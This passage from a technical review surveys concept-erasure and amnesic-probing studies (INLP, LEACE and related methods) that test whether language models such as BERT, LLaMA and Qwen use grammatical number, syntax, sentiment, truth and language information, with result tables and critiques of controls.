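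The gap between the two removal methods supports this reading. SAL and LEACE delete the same directions and differ only in where they put the vectors afterward, yet for LLaMA 7B their effects differ by 1.51 bits, more than the entire effect of LEACE.

The random control can't show how much of LEACE's effect is damage of this kind, because 17 random directions carry only about 0.4 percent of the squared length of LLaMA 7B's 4,096-dimensional vectors. Random erasure has its largest effect on Pythia 160M, whose 768-dimensional vectors lose about 2 percent of their squared length. *LEACE* says that scrubbing needs more validation, particularly on concepts much narrower than part of speech and with measures of whether behaviour changes as expected.

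### Grammatical number in BERT

Grammatical number suits amnesic probing because it is a narrow property and subject-verb agreement has a predictable outcome. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* tested whether BERT uses number in subject-verb agreement, with sentences from Wikipedia. The researchers used INLP to remove number at a single layer, either from the subject noun or from the blank where the verb belongs, and measured how far agreement accuracy fell.

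| Layer | Directions removed from the subject | Drop (points) | Directions removed from the blank | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 32 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 70 | 29 | 26 | 1 |
| 5 | 37 | 29 | 17 | 0 |
| 6 | 48 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| 7 | 52 | 9 | 44 | 0 |
| 8 | 64 | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| 9 | 39 | 0 | 22 | 9 |
| 10 | 22 | 0 | 22 | 29 |
| 11 | 39 | 0 | 26 | 33 |
| 12 | 26 | 0 | 33 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by at most 1 point, except at layer 0, where it fell 6 points at the subject and 3 at the blank. A drop of about 30 points removes nearly all of the model's advantage over always choosing the singular, which was right about 70 percent of the time in Canby and colleagues' similar test.

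The drops move from the subject to the blank in higher layers, which shows roughly when the noun's number reaches the verb's position. The researchers place this transfer between layers 3 and 8. The layer 8 results are puzzling because BERT loses only 4 points when number is removed from the subject and nothing when it is removed from the blank. If only those two positions held the information, at least one of the removals would cause a larger drop.

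Blocking attention from every word to the subject's vector lowered accuracy by up to about 40 percent, but blocking it only from the blank lowered accuracy by about 10 percent. This suggests that much of the information reaches the blank through other words in the sentence, so removing it at the subject or the blank misses the copies in those words. Blocking attention in any single layer had practically no effect, so the transfer is also spread over several layers.

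The study also found that BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. In the first six layers, the weights of probes trained on the two classes point in nearly opposite directions, and in later layers they are roughly at right angles. In the lowest layers, a probe trained on verbs gets the number of nouns systematically wrong. The researchers suggest that ambiguous words are responsible, since a form such as "hit" can be a singular noun or a plural verb. English endings would have the same effect, because "-s" marks plural nouns but singular verbs.

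BERT might not use a difference found between probes, so the researchers applied each removal to the other class. Removing the verb encoding from the subject noun did not harm agreement, and neither did removing the noun encoding from the blank. This result also serves as a control, because the swapped removals delete directions that a classifier learned for predicting number, just as the original removals do.

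The effect of deleting number from nouns on BERT's choice between verb forms such as "goes" and "go" is one of the firmest findings in the literature on syntax. INLP deleted between 17 and 70 directions, when one is enough to guard a two-valued property against linear probes, so it certainly removed other information too. But the two verb forms differ only in number, so general damage would have to disturb that one preference, and neither random nor misplaced deletions do. It is still unknown whether BERT falls back on a default number after the removal. If it does, the size of the drop would depend on how many subjects in the test set have that number.

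Agreement also depends on where clauses begin and end. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", the boundaries of the relative clause show that "keys" can't be the subject of "goes". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a 2021 experiment in which Ravfogel and others used INLP to find the directions encoding these boundaries. When they changed the vector at the hidden verb along these directions, the model's verb choices changed as grammar predicts. This is consistent with the null result for phrase boundaries, because the output step can ignore a boundary that an earlier layer has already used to find the subject. Such results may not always transfer. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* cites another 2021 study, by Tucker and others, in which the effects of editing syntactic information varied between models and between probes.

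### Agreement in newer models

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, tested agreement in six models that write text from left to right: three sizes of GPT-2, LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 9 billion and Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. Unlike amnesic probing, Schiffman's method starts from the model's output and needs no probe. The output here is the score

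f = (logit of "are" + logit of "were") − (logit of "is" + logit of "was"),

which is high when the model expects a plural verb. The method looks for directions in which the vectors vary a lot and to which f is also sensitive. In each model it found one dominant direction in a late layer.

Schiffman measured agreement by the probability that a sentence with a plural subject gets a higher f than one with a singular subject. This probability is 1 for perfect agreement and 0.5 for guessing. It stayed at 0.91 or higher in every model when only a single direction was kept. Deleting that direction lowered it to 0.25 or less, and reversing each vector along that direction lowered it to 0.10 or less. In one model, reversing the direction for "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman applied a similar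 edit at every step of free text generation, the models also made agreement errors with verbs not used to compute f, such as "has" and "have".

Finding a single direction agrees with the theory of linear guardedness, which predicts one for a two-valued property, and suggests that most of the dozens of directions INLP removed from BERT were unnecessary. The comparison is limited because f covers only four verbs and because the method selects directions by their effect on f. Some effect on f is therefore built in, which isn't so for a direction that comes from labelled words. The generation results are better evidence because they go beyond the four verbs.

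The other limit is that the models score well below 0.5 after deletion, whereas a model that had only lost information about number would score about 0.5. They still have information about number but use it in reverse. One possible cause is that other components normally push against the main signal and are left unopposed when it is deleted, as Ahmad and colleagues found for judgements of truth. Another is that, without the subject's number, the verb agrees with a nearer noun such as "cabinets". In either case, the score after deletion reflects more than the loss of one property.

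*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a much smaller model, Pythia-70m, using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. It traced part of the mechanism to a single sparse autoencoder feature that responds to plural nouns for animate things. Removing this feature from the subject weakens plural agreement in the verb, and adding it to other subjects strengthens that agreement. The study describes the feature as only partly responsible, so removing it leaves other contributions to number in place.

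Work on other languages has largely moved from deleting information to swapping it between sentences. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses distributed alignment search, which learns a set of directions and replaces a vector's values along them with those from another sentence. The researchers can then test whether directions learned in one language control the same construction in another. Swapping also avoids the objection that an erased vector corresponds to no possible sentence, because each replacement value comes from a real sentence.

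Some newer studies use removal but measure its effect on probes. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) took sentence representations from large language models and removed the average vector of each syntactic pattern (a sequence of parts of speech). A linear classifier then became much worse at identifying a sentence's pattern, while removing shuffled averages had a minimal effect. Matching sentences to their paraphrases became about 5 percent more successful. So the edit removes syntax from these vectors without harming what they encode about meaning. Testing whether the models use the syntax would require measuring the effect on their own predictions.

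*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) applied LEACE to two speech models that answer questions about recordings, but it erased the words themselves, not their grammar. Accuracy fell to between 0 and 0.3 percent on every task, whereas random erasure lowered it by 4 and 1.5 points on two tasks that can be solved from the words alone. In one of the models, an edit meant for acoustic information also damaged the text information, so the two were not cleanly separable.

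### Grammatical structure in translation and parsing

Tasks other than word prediction might also need syntax. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* tested whether a model uses grammatical structure to handle sentence patterns that were not in its training data. The researchers trained two versions of a small transformer from scratch on 80,000 generated English sentences, one to translate them into Japanese and the other to produce formal representations of their meaning. The transformer had three layers to read the input and three to write the output.

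In the training data, prepositional phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". The test sentences attached them to indirect objects ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup"). The model was right at least 99.8 percent of the time on patterns seen in training. It got 47.0 percent of translations and 55.3 percent of parses exactly right when the phrase modified an indirect object, and almost none when it modified a subject.

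The researchers then learned which weights to switch off to find a part of the network that does better. For indirect objects, this subnetwork got 91 percent right on both tasks. Because they trained the switches on other sentences of the new pattern, the result shows that the trained network contains a solution, but not that it would have applied one unaided.

The researchers next used LEACE at every layer to remove either constituency (where phrases begin and end) or dependency relations. Removing either one reduced the subnetwork's accuracy almost to zero, except for dependency relations in the translation model. But removing only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects reduced accuracy much less than removing all constituency. A model that built its answer from the grammatical structure should have failed completely without that information. The researchers conclude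 that the subnetwork relies partly on structure and partly on some other solution.

Repeating the removal at different stages of training suggests that the model learned its second solution, the shortcut, early and improved its use of syntax afterwards. In translation, accuracy after the removal had mostly stopped changing after 200 of the 500 passes through the data, while the unedited subnetwork's accuracy kept rising.

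For the subject pattern, removing the information about phrases that modify direct objects considerably improved the subnetwork's accuracy, especially in parsing. This is probably because the subnetwork had learned too strongly to associate such phrases with direct objects. An accuracy gain after a removal is unusual, and collateral damage can't easily explain it.

The drops in accuracy could reflect damage to the model, because the researchers count an output as correct only if every token is right, so one error per sentence is enough to take accuracy to zero. They therefore checked whether the edited model still held non-syntactic information. They trained a linear classifier on the last layer that reads the input to translate each content word separately, and counted the sentences in which it got every content word right.

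| Model | No removal (%) | Constituency removed (%) | Dependency removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 90.1 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| Subnetwork for indirect objects | 87.9 | 83.8 | 89.3 |
| Subnetwork for subjects | 88.0 | 81.2 | 88.2 |

Removing dependency relations from the vectors barely affects how well a new classifier can recover word meanings, while removing constituency lowers its score by up to 7 points. This is a good test of the information in the vectors but a weaker test of the model's behaviour, because the classifier can adapt to the edited vectors and the frozen layers that produce the translation can't.

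The check for leftover syntax has a similar gap. New linear probes labelled every word correctly in 0 percent of sentences after nearly all the removals, and in at most 9.7 percent after the rest. But a probe that labelled 70 percent of words correctly would get every word right in only about 3 percent of ten-word sentences, so a good deal of information can remain even when the score is near zero. This matters mainly for the accuracy that survived removal, which could come from leftover syntax instead of a shortcut.

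### Nested brackets

In natural language, nobody knows for certain which information a task requires. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on a task where this is clear, using sequences of nested brackets of up to 40 types, such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent bracket still open. Depth and distance also describe the nesting. Depth is the number of brackets open at a given point, and distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree that the nesting forms.

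Probes could read depth from the last layer, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true values in the basic model. Removing the probe's directions for depth did not reduce performance on the harder versions of the task. For distance, Sharma and colleagues deleted subspaces of different sizes from 64-dimensional vectors and compared the loss of accuracy on long-distance bracket pairs with the loss from deleting random subspaces.

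| Directions removed | Distance subspace (points lost) | Random subspace (points lost) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

The random control lowered accuracy far more than removing depth and distance did, the reverse of the usual pattern. By contrast, blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a randomly chosen connection. The researchers conclude that the models use this connection rather than the depth and distance that probes can decode.

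The conclusion is less general than it sounds. The distance probe had a correlation of only 0.35 and predicted the true values worse than always guessing their average would, so there was little decodable distance information to remove. Depth can't determine which type of bracket comes next, so the model did not need it for the accuracy measure. The probes came from the output of the last layer, so the removal is only weak evidence about whether earlier computation used either property.

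A further test by Sharma and colleagues suggests that the probe's directions, which seemed useless at the output, may well help the model find the right bracket one step earlier. They translated these directions into the vectors that the second layer uses to decide where to attend, and removed them there. Attention to the matching bracket, normally about 0.98 or higher, fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 directions and by 0.89 when they removed 32. Some of that fall may be general damage, because removing 8 random directions from the representations was also very harmful in this small model.

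## Findings on semantic properties

Semantic properties are harder to test than grammatical ones, partly because their labels are less clear-cut. People rarely disagree about whether a verb is singular. Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022), in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, asked about four people per translation whether a Dutch translation had rendered an idiom word for word, and all of them agreed on only 77 percent of the translations.

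Semantic properties also correlate with topic and vocabulary. Happy and sad texts use different words, so removing sentiment also removes some information about which words a text contains, and a model may need that information for other purposes.

A semantic property may also be spread across many directions. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether a single direction can capture sentiment, since its representation may vary with how people use the language. But an inefficient removal method can make a compact property look spread out. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested whether a probe could tell correct answers from incorrect ones in five language models. The probe ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about half the time after R-LACE, which is chance, but 58 to 75 percent of the time after 32 rounds of INLP.

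### Named entities in BERT

Elazar and colleagues removed the 19 named-entity labels from BERT's last layer with INLP.

| | Word visible | Word hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Directions removed | 133 | 95 |
| Accuracy, intact BERT (%) | 94.00 | 57.71 |
| Accuracy after removal (%) | 83.14 | 48.39 |
| Accuracy after random removal (%) | 92.56 | 56.88 |
| Accuracy with true labels restored (%) | 96.06 | 60.35 |
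| KL divergence after removal | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| KL divergence after random removal | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Removing named-entity information hurt BERT far more than the random control did in both settings, and Elazar and colleagues conclude that this information matters for word prediction.

The averages don't show which predictions got worse. About 86 percent of words aren't part of a name. If BERT predicted hidden names as accurately as other hidden words, names would account for about 8 of its 57.71 points of accuracy. The removal lowered accuracy by 9.3 points, so it probably also made BERT worse at predicting ordinary words. BERT may use the information that a missing word isn't a name to rule out names, or INLP may have deleted something else. Separate accuracy figures for names and other words would help distinguish these explanations.

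The size of the effect is also uncertain. INLP deleted 95 to 133 directions when 18 would have been enough. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found much smaller drops for other properties with gentler edits, but they did not rerun the test for named entities, so the drops in the table are best read as upper limits.

### Natural language inference

For most properties, nobody knows in advance whether a model should use them. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) uses a natural language inference task whose answer depends on exactly two properties. The task is to decide whether one sentence entails (implies) another that differs from it in a single noun phrase.

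One of the two properties is the lexical relation between the old phrase and the new one, meaning whether the new phrase is more general, more specific or unrelated. The other is the monotonicity of the context. In an upward context, a statement stays true when a more general term replaces the original. In a downward context, such as a negated sentence, it stays true when the replacement is more specific.

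| Context | New phrase | Example | Entailment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | More general | She bought a dog → She bought an animal | Yes |
| Upward | More specific | She bought an animal → She bought a dog | No |
| Downward | More general | She didn't buy a dog → She didn't buy an animal | No |
| Downward | More specific | She didn't buy an animal → She didn't buy a dog | Yes |

If the new phrase is unrelated, there is no entailment in either context.

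Rozanova and colleagues tested five BERT and RoBERTa models trained for inference. They applied INLP to the final vector that enters each model's classifier, removing each property separately and then both together as a single label with six values. As a sanity check, they also removed the correct answer. If INLP deletes all linear information about the answer, a classifier that depends on that information should fail.

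Only two of the models solved the task well, with about 80 percent accuracy. Both were versions of RoBERTa with extra training. The table shows their results.

| Property removed | Model 1: probe before → after (%) | Model 1: change in task accuracy (points) | Model 2: probe before → after (%) | Model 2: change in task accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical relation | 80.6 → 40.2 | +0.06 | 62.7 → 26.2 | +0.11 |
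| Monotonicity | 87.7 → 41.4 | −0.09 | 89.8 → 46.5 | 0 |
| Both | 64.5 → 20.5 | +0.32 | 57.6 → 8.1 | −1.67 |
| Correct answer | 78.1 → 40.6 | −1.57 | 82.8 → 57.9 | −16.53 |

By the usual reasoning, neither model uses lexical relation or monotonicity, even though the correct answer depends only on these two properties. In Model 1, even removing information about the correct answer had little effect.

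The null result for monotonicity shows that the classifier doesn't need this property, but earlier layers may well have used it. They may already have combined monotonicity with whether the replacement is more general or more specific, and stored the resulting answer along a separate direction. If the two kinds of replacement are equally common, upward and downward contexts produce entailment equally often, so monotonicity alone does not correlate with the answer. An edit can then remove monotonicity and leave the answer intact.

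The result for the correct answer is harder to explain. Rozanova and colleagues attribute it to the number of dimensions. With only two or three labels, INLP deletes few directions from a long vector, and the rest may contain the same information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) offers some support from other tasks, where deleting 256 directions from 768-dimensional layers reduced a probe to chance in only 4 of 16 cases.

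Redundancy cannot be the whole explanation, though, because INLP stops only when a new linear probe fails, and a linear classifier should then fail too. Rozanova and colleagues describe the final classification layer as linear, but the standard RoBERTa classifier has a nonlinear hidden layer before it, which could use traces of the property that linear probes miss.

The probes may also have missed linear information. After the removal, the monotonicity probes scored 41 and 47 percent, although always guessing the more common of two labels gives at least 50. This suggests that the probes' training sentences differed systematically from the test sentences, and such a mismatch can make a probe fail even when the information is still there.

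Whatever the cause, the random-direction control could not reveal the problem, because deleting a few random directions never affected accuracy either. Actually removing the property with no effect therefore looked the same as removing something irrelevant.

Rozanova and colleagues therefore tried the reverse edit, which they call mnestic probing. It runs INLP as usual but keeps only the directions that the probes found. If P is the matrix that removes the property, the mnestic edit multiplies each vector by I − P, where I is the identity matrix. They applied the edit after every round, so the classifier received a few directions at first and more with each round.

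Keeping the directions for the correct answer, or for lexical relation and monotonicity together, raised accuracy sharply within the first rounds. Keeping only the lexical relation directions did almost as well. Keeping only the monotonicity directions also raised accuracy, but not much faster than keeping random ones. Correlations in the task could explain this difference. Unrelated replacements never produce entailment, so lexical relation, unlike monotonicity, is informative about the answer by itself.

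A mnestic edit shows whether the kept directions are enough for the classifier, not whether it needs them. Accuracy tends to rise as more directions are restored, whichever ones they are, so the speed of the rise is only informative when compared with the rise for random directions. That comparison needs many random draws, because three random directions sometimes matched the accuracy of the full vector and sometimes fell far below it.

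### Idioms in machine translation

Dankers and colleagues studied models that translate English into seven European languages. An idiom such as "see eye to eye" needs a paraphrase in most languages, but the models translated 76 to 82 percent of figurative idioms word for word. They identified word-for-word translations automatically by checking whether a translation contained the literal equivalent of one of the idiom's main words.

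They then trained 50 INLP classifiers to separate idioms that a model would paraphrase from those it would translate literally. They removed the resulting directions from the idiom's words in the first five sets of encoder vectors (the encoder reads the English sentence) and reran only the sentences that the model had paraphrased before.

After the edit, some idioms that the models had paraphrased became literal. The Dutch model had translated "we don't see eye to eye" with a phrase meaning that people disagree, but then produced "we zien geen oog tegen oog", roughly "we see no eye against eye". The Danish model had correctly translated "across the board in Britain", but then translated "board" as a board of directors.

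For comparison, Dankers and colleagues removed information about whether the idiom's words were more or less frequent than average. The table shows the share of paraphrases that became word-for-word translations, averaged over idioms.

| Target language | Paraphrase information removed (%) | Word frequency removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 36 | 34 |
| German | 33 | 33 |
| Swedish | 27 | 27 |
| Danish | 32 | 27 |
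| French | 37 | 30 |
| Italian | 39 | 34 |
| Spanish | 40 | 30 |

Removing word frequency worked almost as well, and equally well in German and Swedish. Dankers and colleagues take this as a sign that idiomatic translations are brittle, so a model falls back on literal translation when it loses information. This is plausible, since the models usually translate literally. But it weakens the evidence that the models use the particular information the INLP classifiers found. Running the same edit on idioms that a model had translated literally would have shown whether the edit can also make translations idiomatic.

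The edit also weakened the model's attention among the idiom's words and strengthened it between those words and the rest of the sentence, as happens when a phrase is literal. Most paraphrases remained, however, and the researchers conclude that the models' encoding of figurative meaning is not purely linear. Later layers may also have rebuilt some of that meaning.

### Gender in biographies

*LEACE* also used the biographies to test whether a classifier that predicts professions depends on gender. The classifier is a logistic regression on BERT's vectors for the biographies, and a single LEACE edit removed gender from those vectors.

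*LEACE* measures bias by the true-positive-rate gap. If a classifier recognises 90 percent of female nurses but 70 percent of male nurses, the gap for nursing is 0.2. To combine the gaps across professions, the paper squares them, averages the squares and takes the square root.

| Condition | Profession accuracy (%) | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3 | 0.198 |
| Gender removed, classifier unchanged | 77.3 | 0.084 |
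| Gender removed, classifier refitted | 78.1 | 0.158 |

The edit more than halved the gap and lowered accuracy by only two points. Before the edit, the classifier tended to favour women in professions with many women. The edit reduced the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women from 0.867 to 0.392. This is good evidence that the original classifier's errors depended on gender information, though some of the change could come from features of professions that correlate with gender.

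Refitting, or training a new profession classifier on the edited vectors, brought back about two thirds of the bias that the edit had removed. This is possible because linear guardedness holds only over all the biographies together, while the bias gap compares women and men within the same profession.

Refitting the classifier recovered 0.8 of the 2 points of lost accuracy, so that part of the loss arose because the old classifier's weights no longer suited the edited vectors. The other 1.2 points were probably lost because the edit deleted information about professions along with gender.

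Amnesic probing concerns the unchanged classifier. For anyone who wants to prevent bias in future classifiers, the refitted result is much less encouraging.

### Sentiment and emotion

Recent studies have applied the same kind of test to large language models, usually by deleting one or a few directions, but not all of them include a control. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) deleted directions for different moral concerns and found that each deletion did the most harm on text about that concern. The researchers call these checks preliminary and uncontrolled.

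Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, looked for a direction that runs from negative to positive feeling. Radwan wrote roughly 50 short passages for each of nine categories, such as joy, fear and neutral, averaged a model's vectors within each category, and took the direction along which the nine averages differ most as the sentiment axis. Radwan then deleted this axis at every layer and every token while the model judged whether 872 sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

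| Model | Intact (%) | Axis deleted (%) | Drop (points) | Drop with a random direction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 87.96 | 82.45 | 5.5 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.40 | 68.58 | 15.8 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.61 | 50.46 | 37.2 | 0.08 |

The axis clearly matters more than a random direction, but a single random direction is an easy control to beat, and Radwan drew only three per model.

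Qwen3-8B's 37-point drop is the largest and the hardest to interpret. It left the model at about 50 percent, the score of a model that gives the same answer every time. Adding the axis during text generation could steer the sentiment of Llama models but not of Qwen models. If Qwen3-8B used this axis to represent sentiment, we might expect both removing and adding it to affect sentiment, so general damage to the model may explain part of the drop.

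A stricter control can make such effects much smaller. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eight emotions in two Qwen2.5 models, each the average vector for one emotion minus the average for the other seven. The directions span seven dimensions. Deleting these dimensions at a single layer lowered accuracy at judging the sentiment of 600 tweets by 9.33 points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger one. Deleting seven random dimensions lowered it by 0.78 and 0.46 points.

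Deleting the emotion directions also removed much more of each vector's squared length than deleting random directions did, 4.66 versus 0.77 percent in the smaller model and 8.10 versus 0.35 percent in the larger one. Khan and colleagues therefore weakened the emotion edit for each text until it changed the vectors only as much as the random edit did. Averaged over 50 random draws, the loss from the weakened edit was 2.39 and 1.10 points larger than the loss from random deletion. On film reviews, the extra loss was 0.66 and 0.57 points, and none of the film-review effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

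This comparison is probably too strict. By a rough calculation from the averages, the emotion edit could remove only about 40 percent of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20 percent in the larger one to match the random edit, which leaves emotion decodable. The alternative is to keep the full emotion edit and delete more random directions (about 42 in the smaller model and 166 in the larger one) to remove the same squared length. The true excess probably lies between the matched and unmatched results.

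Even a clear excess wouldn't show that the models use emotion to judge sentiment. The emotion directions contained 41 to 67 percent of the squared length of the direction that separates positive from negative texts, so deleting them also deletes much of the sentiment information. Khan and colleagues say their results do not establish a specifically emotional mechanism.

### The truth of a statement

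Probes can often detect from a language model's representations whether a statement is true. *Decodability is Not Causality* tested which parts of such a probe affect the output of Google's Gemma-2-9B. The prompts told the model to answer incorrectly when judging whether factual statements were true or false. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's direction into features. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe, and separately by how strongly small changes to them affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

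Deleting 16 features that ranked high for both the probe and influence on the model's answer changed that answer for 13 percent of statements, and deleting 54 changed it for 27 percent. Deleting the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed about 6 percent, and deleting random features changed 1 percent. When the features were ranked on one half of the data and deleted on the other, the gap was smaller, at 12.2 percent for shared features and 8.5 percent for probe-only ones. The shared features also have some built-in advantage, because the researchers selected them for their influence on the answer.

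In a test on 800 statements, the edit changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". It therefore pushed the model towards "False", whereas we would expect cleanly erasing information about truth to make the model uncertain. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar bias after adding a truth direction instead of deleting it. Depending on the sign of the added direction, truthful answers could become more common when the true value was 1 and less common when it was 0, or the reverse. Accuracy over all statements can hide such opposite effects, so it is safer to report it separately for true and false statements.

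Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English text. They gave it prompts that contained a false claim and collected 25 cases in which it repeated the falsehood although its intermediate vectors still pointed to the correct answer. They trained a probe for truth that was 77 percent accurate, but deleting its direction restored none of the 25 correct answers. Deleting the direction associated with the false answer's token restored 11, while deleting a random direction restored none.

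The probe result is weaker evidence than it seems. If the model used the truth direction, deleting it should make correct answers wrong, but there is no reason to expect it to make wrong answers correct. A better test would delete the direction in cases the model gets right. Deleting the false answer's direction makes that answer less likely almost by design. The replacement answers are more informative, and 11 of them were correct.

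### The language of a text

*When Less Language is More* (2025) proposed that information about a text's language interferes with a model's reasoning, and that suppressing it improves answers to mathematical problems in several languages. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on problems in eleven languages. They estimated the language directions from 7,500 problems and their translations, and tested the edits on another 250.

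Deleting ten language directions at one layer reduced the original language probe's accuracy from 100 percent to between 24 and 36 percent in three of four models. New probes trained on the edited vectors still identified the language with more than 99.7 percent accuracy. So much information may have survived partly because the language directions came from a different collection of problems.

The random control had no effect on the original probe. But deleting the ten directions along which the vectors varied most, chosen without language labels, damaged the probe about as much as deleting the language directions did. Most of the damage to that probe therefore wasn't specific to language, and the random control alone would not have shown this.

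Punglia and colleagues edited one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, while it solved problems. They tried 37 variants of an edit that weakened the language directions in the middle layers and strengthened them in the upper layers. They counted how often the answer was correct, how often it was in the language of the question, and how often it was both.

| Edit | Correct (%) | Right language (%) | Both (%) |
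|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80 | 99.82 | 62.62 |
| Ten directions, half strength | 65.75 | 80.58 | 53.82 |
| One direction | 64.47 | 99.31 | 64.22 |

The edit that gave the highest accuracy also made the model answer in the wrong language about a fifth of the time. Punglia and colleagues got a similar gain without any edit by replacing the worked examples and the answer cue in the prompt with Chinese versions. Accuracy on the nine languages other than English and Chinese rose by 3.42 points, while the share of answers in the right language fell by more than 95 points. The edit may therefore have raised accuracy by switching the model to a language in which it solves these problems better, so the gain doesn't show that language information interferes with reasoning.

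Editing a single direction avoids this problem but improves the combined measure by only 1.6 points. Punglia and colleagues chose this edit from the 37 variants based on its results on the same 250 problems, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.
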